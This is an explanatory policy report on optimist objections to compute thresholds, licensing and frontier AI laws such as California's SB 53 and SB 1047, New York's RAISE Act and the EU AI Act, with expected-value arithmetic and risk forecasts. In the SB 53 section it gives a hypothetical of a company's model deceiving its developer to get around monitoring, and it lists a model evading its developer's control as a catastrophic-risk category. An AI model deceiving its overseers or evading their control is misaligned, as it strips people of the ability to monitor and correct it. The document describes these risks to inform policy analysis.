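# Optimist opposition to compute caps, AI licensing and frontier model legislation

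## What compute thresholds, caps, licences and developer duties require

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these rules apply only above a set amount of computing power. Supporters of the rules are mostly worried about catastrophes in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon, runs a large cyberattack by itself or escapes its developer's control. Many opponents of the rules are optimists, meaning they think an AI-caused catastrophe is unlikely, whatever they think of AI's other harms. Pessimists think it is likely enough to call for preventive rules. This report uses both labels without praise or blame.

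"Regulating AI" can mean anything from requiring a company to publish a document to forbidding it to train a model. Someone who would tolerate a Duty to publish may still oppose a ban on training, so the arguments are hard to understand without knowing what each rule requires.

### Counting training compute

An AI model of the current sort is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training the developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the prediction improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one basic arithmetic step such as an addition. For language models a rule of thumb gives a decent estimate:

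training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting steps per token. Making a prediction costs about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token, and then only that part counts.)

Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Its largest version has 405 billion of them and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

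6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's heavier duties begin, and a little over a third of the 10^26 that triggers the American state laws. Training on the same amount of text, Meta would have needed a model of about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

The formula covers the main training run. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer must also count the computing it uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that shape how the model behaves. The total excludes computing used for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found the same gap in the EU's AI Act and the American federal order of 2023.

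A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three practical reasons thresholds appeal to regulators: large training runs are hard to hide because they need a great deal of hardware and electricity, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and operations can be counted. But Ansari found that regulators currently rely on developers' own figures, and that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical means of checking them.

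Thresholds also give the term "frontier model" a legal meaning alongside its looser one, so a model can be among the most capable of its time and still fall well outside the legal definition. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the looser meaning in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, and their examples from March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The state laws define a frontier model as any foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a frontier developer as whoever trains one. By the rule of thumb, a model with 32 billion parameters would need some 520 trillion training tokens to qualify, over thirty times as many as were used for Llama 3.1. Bommasani and colleagues still call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

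### Five kinds of rule and one invented company

Suppose a company called Tallis earns $2 billion a year and plans a model that will take 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The legal consequences depend on which kind of rule it faces.

Under a transparency law, which relies on disclosure rules, Tallis has to publish a safety plan, describe the model when it comes out and report serious incidents to the authorities. It may still release the model on the day it chooses, even if every outside expert finds the plan inadequate.

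A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable care and makes it liable if it doesn't. An early version of New York's RAISE Act imposed one. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to put in place "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, and the state attorney general could sue those that did not. Tallis could still release a model without anyone's permission, but it would have to guess what a court would later call appropriate, and could owe a lot of money if it guessed wrong.

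Pre-deployment licensing replaces the guess with a wait for approval. Tallis submits its evidence to a public authority and may not release the model, or in stricter versions begin training it, until the authority approves. If the authority is unconvinced or merely slow, the model stays unreleased. The order President Trump signed in June 2026 comes close to this but doesn't require approval. According to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, it asks companies to voluntarily give officials access to new models for 30 days before release.

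A compute cap is an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed. With a cap at 10^26, Tallis would have to halve its planned run, however good its safety work was. Caps and thresholds are easy to confuse because the same figure can serve as either, but Tallis could lawfully train above a threshold if it did the required paperwork. Some proposals would build the limit into the chips. Ansari's survey of hardware describes one, from Ramiah and colleagues, in which a chip halts by itself once it reaches its allowance. These chips do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take a further four years before enough of them were in use.

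A pause forbids further training for a period, or until some condition is met. Tallis could keep selling its existing models, but its new model would be delayed, along with every other developer's. In 2026 some laboratory leaders proposed a milder measure called pacing, which would deliberately slow capability gains without halting them.

### The main instruments

| Instrument | Date | Trigger | Main duty | Status, December 2026 |
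|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP; separately, very large computing clusters | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training cost | Reasonable care against catastrophic harm, with liability | Vetoed September 2024 |
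| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a registration; report incidents within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
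| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

None of the six is a licence, a cap or a pause. SB 1047 is the only one built around a duty of care, and it failed. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of what became SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found a wider move in state bills from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. By mid-2026 the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, saw signs of a consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks.

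Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model (the EU's term for a foundation model) trained on more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, as Ansari explains in his hardware survey. Its developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The Act lets regulators change the threshold but sets no formula for doing so. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the EU threshold but falls outside the rules of all three American states.

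Those three states share most of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, and John Bailey compares the three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market policy group. The template begins with a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

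- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Nor does a fall in a company's share value.

With $2 billion in revenue, Tallis would be a "large frontier developer" in all three states, where the threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. California would require it to publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects the model's parameters from theft and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. Tallis would write the framework itself, and the statute sets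 no maximum level of risk, but the company would have to follow the framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it released a model, it would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it would have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It could not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

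A frontier developer below the revenue line has much lighter duties. It must report incidents and publish a short notice with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The civil penalties in all three statutes apply only to the large developers.

Suppose Tallis's model deceives the company to get around its monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. California requires Tallis to report it within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, allows 72 hours, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious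 injury. If Tallis hides the incident, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The New York and Illinois statutes share a clause that is better described as registration, though it resembles a licence. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the programme's costs paid. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Neither law lets officials reject it because they think the model dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs. New York's requirements could expand, since the office in charge may write rules and consider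 additional reporting requirements.

Illinois goes furthest. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the statute and its own framework, but is not required to judge whether the framework is any good.

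Opponents shaped these bills before they became law. To address their concerns, California legislators removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

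The 10^26 figure may also change. Under the process described in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definitions still fit, but it can only recommend changes.

### Who is on which side

The best-known optimists are researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, and investors such as Marc Andreessen. The wider opposition includes open-source developers, free-market policy groups and officials, who do not always say how likely they think a catastrophe is. Many of them support permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try new technology without prior approval and that the law deals with harms afterwards. Many also fear regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the companies it governs. Their positions differ in detail.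 *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) treats managing risk in the industries that use AI as equally important to managing it in frontier models. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls for light-touch federal rules. The Trump administration spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and trying to block state safety laws, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports a marked shift after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

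The pessimists include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and groups such as the Center for AI Safety. They also disagree on a remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international halt, while others would accept audits and incident reports. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, called one bill in Congress the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but opposed it as drafted because its broad preemption would displace state laws.

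## How a low estimate of risk becomes an argument against regulation

Thinking that an AI catastrophe is unlikely is not by itself a reason to oppose a law against one. House fires are unlikely too, and most people accept rules about smoke alarms. An opponent needs some further premises, and the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Without the rule, an AI-caused catastrophe is unlikely.
2. The rule would remove only a small part of that risk.
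3. The rule's costs are large and close to certain.
4. Governments should choose the option with the highest expected value. (To get it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.)

Therefore governments should reject the rule.

Leading optimists lean on different premises. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun mostly press the first. Ng, in 2015, compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Marc Andreessen agrees with them about the risk but puts more weight on costs, and wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the fears "a panic" and leaves safety to the developers, which amounts to the first two premises together. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend the first premise in detail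 and put a number on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue mainly that restrictive rules would do little good at a high price, and they reject the fourth premise outright. (What actually moves these people may be something else again.)

### When a rule pays for itself

If governments do choose by expected value, a rule is worth having when

p × r × L > C

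where p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that probability the rule removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and C is what the rule costs. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C / (r × L). The rule pays if p is above that.

A hypothetical rule costs $10 billion, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $100 trillion, a bit less than the world produces in a year. These figures were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not anyone's estimates. If the rule removes 10% of the risk, the break-even probability is 10^10 / (0.1 × 10^14), or 0.1%. If it removes only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability is 1%.

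Two people who agree that p is 0.5% can still disagree about the law, which costs $10 billion. Someone who thinks the law removes a tenth of the risk would value it at $50 billion, while someone who thinks it removes a hundredth would value it at only $5 billion.

The break-even probability also depends heavily on L and C. If eight billion lives are valued at even $1 million each, L is $8,000 trillion, and a $10 billion rule that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at about one chance in 80,000. Forecasters usually give p for the whole period to 2100, so C has to cover the same period. If the rule costs $10 billion every year for 75 years, the total is $750 billion (ignoring discounting), and with the original loss and r at 10% the break-even probability rises to 7.5%. An optimist who argues from a low p therefore has to say how low p is, what the rule does and what it costs.

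### Where the low estimates come from

The most elaborate attempt to estimate p is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI and other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and could earn money by persuading others.

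*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported medians of 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

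After months of argument changed few minds, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, at 0.12%.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were a neutral sample. Among the experts, 42% had attended effective altruist meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have long worried about extinction, which could have raised the experts' risk estimates.

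Belrose and Pope's 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". They base this judgement on an argument about control. Developers can read and change every parameter in a model, choose what to train it on and what to reward it for, and run experiments on it as often as they like. No parent, employer or government has that kind of access to a person, yet people mostly manage to control one another.

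Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, found many of Pope and Belrose's arguments interesting but was much more pessimistic. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* disputes their claim about access, arguing that having a model's parameters is far from understanding them and that research on understanding them is slow. That reply seems right, though it shows only that the advantage of access is smaller than Belrose and Pope think. For judging laws, a bigger limitation of their argument is that easy control does nothing to prevent misuse. A perfectly obedient model will help a poisoner who gives it orders, and expert-level help with weapons is one of the three dangers the American state laws cover.

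With the illustrative cost and loss from above ($10 billion and $100 trillion), each estimate of p implies a minimum share of the risk that a rule must remove:

| Who | Outcome | p | Smallest r at which the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 8.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 2.6% |
| Belrose and Pope | Extinction | 1% | 1% |
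| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.33% |
| Concerned group in the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.05% |

Even the sceptics' figure would justify this rule if the rule removed a twelfth of the risk. But some people's estimates are so low that r hardly matters. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that the tournament's estimates for extinction ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. At one in a million, removing the entire risk would be worth about $100 million, so a $10 billion rule could never be worth its cost. A low enough p therefore does settle the matter, but most of the published low estimates are well above that level.

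The table's figures for p are all estimates. There are no comparable estimates of r, and there are reasonable grounds for thinking it is small. California's SB 53, for instance, lets developers decide what their safety frameworks contain. Such a law might still change what companies do, but expressing that effect as a percentage takes a lot of guesswork.

The formula also needs p to be the probability of catastrophe *without* the rule, but forecasters usually estimate what will happen given what they expect governments to do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, in a project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the survey of May and June 2026, reports that some participants doubted a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters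 to lead to protective mandates first. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's release on safety grounds by 2030. If an estimate is low partly because the forecaster expects regulation, opponents can't fairly use it to argue against that regulation.

### Later forecasts, and which catastrophe they are about

The same 2026 survey asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

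| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% that experts gave in 2022. The panels had different members, though, so the difference is poor evidence that experts have become less worried.

Other surveys produce much higher numbers because they cover smaller harms. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5% likely to have catastrophic results. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts were judging the next five years, and "catastrophic" meant over a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or over $100 billion in losses, which a single year of cyberattacks might cause.

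The American state laws set their thresholds far below extinction, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The closest question in the 2026 survey was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster put it at 70%, although superforecasters are known for their low estimates of extinction risk.

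A high p doesn't settle whether a rule is justified either. Suppose the event costs $100 billion, and a rule removes 10% of the risk. If p is 70%, the rule is worth $7 billion, less than the illustrative $10 billion it costs. The result could change if more than one such event occurred, or if one grew into something worse. An optimist can accept that AI will probably cause a deadly accident within 25 years and still reject the rule on grounds of expected value, but the argument then depends almost entirely on the premises about cost and effectiveness.

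### Forecasters who underestimated AI

By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

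Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for several 2025 benchmarks was close to the actual result. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%.

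The superforecasters' low estimate of p depends on both the chance that very capable AI arrives within the forecast period and the chance of catastrophe if it does. The record bears directly on the first part. Anyone who said 0.38% largely because they thought powerful AI was far off now has a reason to raise the number. The 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how much, since the median expert's figure for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow. Multiplying 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, which is above the 1% break-even point for a rule that removes a hundredth of the risk. This is only a rough calculation, because the factor of five comes from different people answering a question about a different outcome.

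The real disagreement between optimists and pessimists is over the second part of p, and the record provides very little evidence about it. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. A forecaster who misjudged when a machine would win a mathematics medal could still be right that winning one doesn't make it dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts did. About 70% of the superforecasters still expected that impact to be good for the United States over 20 years.

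The superforecasters' 2022 estimates are probably out of date, and probably too low by some unknown amount if the forecasters based them on timing. Nothing in the record shows that the pessimists' estimate of 20% was right.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject most of the figures in the last two sections. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades. New methods can appear quickly, but turning them into products takes longer, and changing how organisations work takes longer still. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In safety-critical work, a system has to prove itself on small jobs before anyone trusts it with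 big ones, so a model that took orders too literally would fail early, before it could cause a disaster. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Their 2024 essay considers how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. Nor is there a theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers use to calculate asteroid risk. That leaves personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's record on other questions. They argue that a habit of exaggerating rare disasters would be almost impossible to detect in such a record. Under a standard scoring rule (the logarithmic score), it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to reliably distinguish a forecaster who always knows the true probability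 from one who is identical except that she never goes below 1%.

Some optimists spend much less effort on the habits that lead people to underestimate risk than on those that lead people to overestimate it. They justify this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof, and that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

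They also concede, as the break-even formula implies, that if governments took even a 1% risk to billions of lives at face value, drastic measures such as halting AI development would be worth considering. They therefore argue that p is unknown, not that it is low, and that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right.

Much regulation passes that test. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. "Nonproliferation", their word for limiting who can have powerful AI, fails the test, and that includes licences and bans on open-weight models. The argument also applies only to catastrophic risk and, as a review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out, doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

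One reader of the 2024 essay asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be *high*. Some of the authors' own preferences seem hard to defend by that standard. They want governments to promote open models, cautiously, and they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They answer that governments should be ready to change course, but that helps only if there is enough time to do so.

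Time is also the problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a "speculative risk", one that further research might show to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled the impact out. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its developers' intent, in the same class. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that one can't set up such a category and then give it low priority. The asteroid example seems to support the reply, because astronomers had seven years and a known method for getting the answer, and nobody can promise either for AI.

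### Can a rule make catastrophe more likely?

Some optimists go further and say that restrictive rules would raise the risk. In the formula, this makes r negative, so the left-hand side is below zero whatever p is. The more likely a catastrophe is, the more harm the rule does, so a pessimist has even more reason than an optimist to check whether the claim is true.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who may build powerful models can increase risk in several ways. If only a few companies may build them, thousands of products will depend on the same models, and a single flaw will expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer independent researchers can study the models closely. Defenders lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while determined attackers build such tools themselves. Governments that rely on keeping the technology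 scarce may neglect other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and be unprepared when it spreads anyway. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, puts the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most.

These mechanisms are plausible, but each depends on the rule restricting access. A law that makes a company publish its safety plan doesn't change anyone's access, so the argument has little force against the state laws now on the books. It has more force against licences and caps, but even there it depends on whether the harm from concentration outweighs the benefit of delay, and nobody has made that comparison. The 2026 essay grants that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time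 to prepare. Even a few months would help someone patching a hospital's computers. The claim that "this policy is likely to raise the risk" is also a forecast about unprecedented events, made by two authors who say such forecasts can't be relied on heavily.

A high estimate of risk can also become an argument against regulation. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, on the grounds that the technology is so dangerous that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

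### Regulation as insurance

People insure their houses, even though premiums exceed the average payout, because they couldn't recover from the loss. Pessimists argue that humanity should likewise give something up to avoid a loss it could never undo, even if the probability is low and nobody knows it exactly.

Uncertainty about the risk matters more than it seems to. If you think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, your best guess is that AI is very safe, but your overall probability of catastrophe is about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the one-in-ten case. Bates objects to reasoning like this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, with uncertainty at each step that spans several orders of magnitude, and warns that "means are misleading" because a few very bad possibilities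 pull the average up. That's a fair objection if the aim is to describe what will probably happen, but a decision based on expected value has to use the mean. So an optimist who accepts the fourth premise has to be confident that the bad possibilities are remote, not just that AI is probably safe.

Extinction is also irreversible, which weakens the usual case for waiting to see what goes wrong. After most disasters, a legislature can pass the law it should have passed before, but it couldn't do so after extinction.

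Regulation differs from household insurance because an insurer signs a contract to pay, while a regulation comes with no guarantee of protection. If a rule barely reduces the risk, the public bears its burdens for almost no benefit. Assuming an enormous loss doesn't fix this. If the loss were infinite, any rule with the faintest chance of helping would be justified, however burdensome, and so would the opposite rule if it had a faint chance too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief the rational bet. An insurance argument needs a finite loss and a believable account of how the rule reduces the risk.

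Rules can also be hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build, publish and research. How serious that is depends on the rule. New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, and could repeal it next year. An international compute cap would need inspectors, treaties and control over chips, and the people running that system would not easily give it up. The insurance argument works best for modest rules that a legislature can cancel, and optimists like Narayanan and Kapoor mind those rules least.

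## California's SB 1047 and the objection to regulating models rather than uses

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill falls between the modest rules that Narayanan and Kapoor accept and the controls on access that they reject. It would have required the largest developers to take precautions before they started training a model and allowed the state to sue developers who were careless, but it would not have required official approval of models. Much of the argument over the bill concerned the objection that the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than how developers build models.

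### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Fine-tuning an existing covered model would also have created a new one if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the two compute figures every year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

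The duties all related to "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

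The text has no definition of "mass casualties". It leaves out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Suppose Tallis, the invented company, expects to spend $400 million on computing for its new model. Before training starts, it has to protect the model from sophisticated thieves, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol explains how Tallis will test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail that an outsider could tell whether the company had followed it. Tallis publishes a redacted copy and shows the attorney general the full version on request. The shutdown duty covers the training run and any copies Tallis still controls.

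Before releasing the model, Tallis has to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remains, Tallis may not release the model or use it for much beyond training and testing. Tallis itself judges whether the risk is unreasonable. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) stressed that developers would not need a licence or permission from the government.

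Within 30 days of the model's release, a senior officer at Tallis signs a statement of compliance for the attorney general, and signs another each year after that. Tallis reports safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026, it hires an independent auditor each year and publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties. Because those duties include reasonable care, this audit would have come closer to judging the quality of the safety work than the audit Illinois later adopted.

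The bill also required cloud companies, and anyone else running a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model and to be able to cut them off. At full speed, a cluster that size could finish a 10^26-operation training run in under 12 days. The bill barred developers from punishing employees and contractors who reported safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, even about a model below the threshold.

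The attorney general would have enforced nearly all of this. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For Tallis, those maximums are $40 million and $120 million. Ordinary injury or property damage was enough for a penalty, and the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation, although California judges grant such orders only to prevent irreparable injury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) therefore overstates the limits on the attorney general when it describes suits as possible only once critical harm was imminent or had happened.

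### What the amendments changed

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was stricter in most ways. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability, or would come close to having one, even after other people modified it. A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make it had many duties, including to "implement all covered guidance" from federal standards bodies, industry practice and a new Frontier Model Division. The draft had no $100 million floor, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was still covered if it performed like one trained with more.

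Wiener had added the dollar floor by July, and in August he accepted a larger set of changes. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The final text matches most of the list.

The bill's standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". In the first draft, the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. That standard concerned results, whereas reasonable care concerns conduct, so a developer can meet the new standard even if harm occurs. Brookings expected the change to mean somewhat less rigour and more legal certainty, because courts have centuries of practice with reasonable care. The final bill also lists factors for courts to weigh, such as whether the developer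 followed its protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar companies.

The perjury penalty went as well, and an ordinary signed statement took its place.

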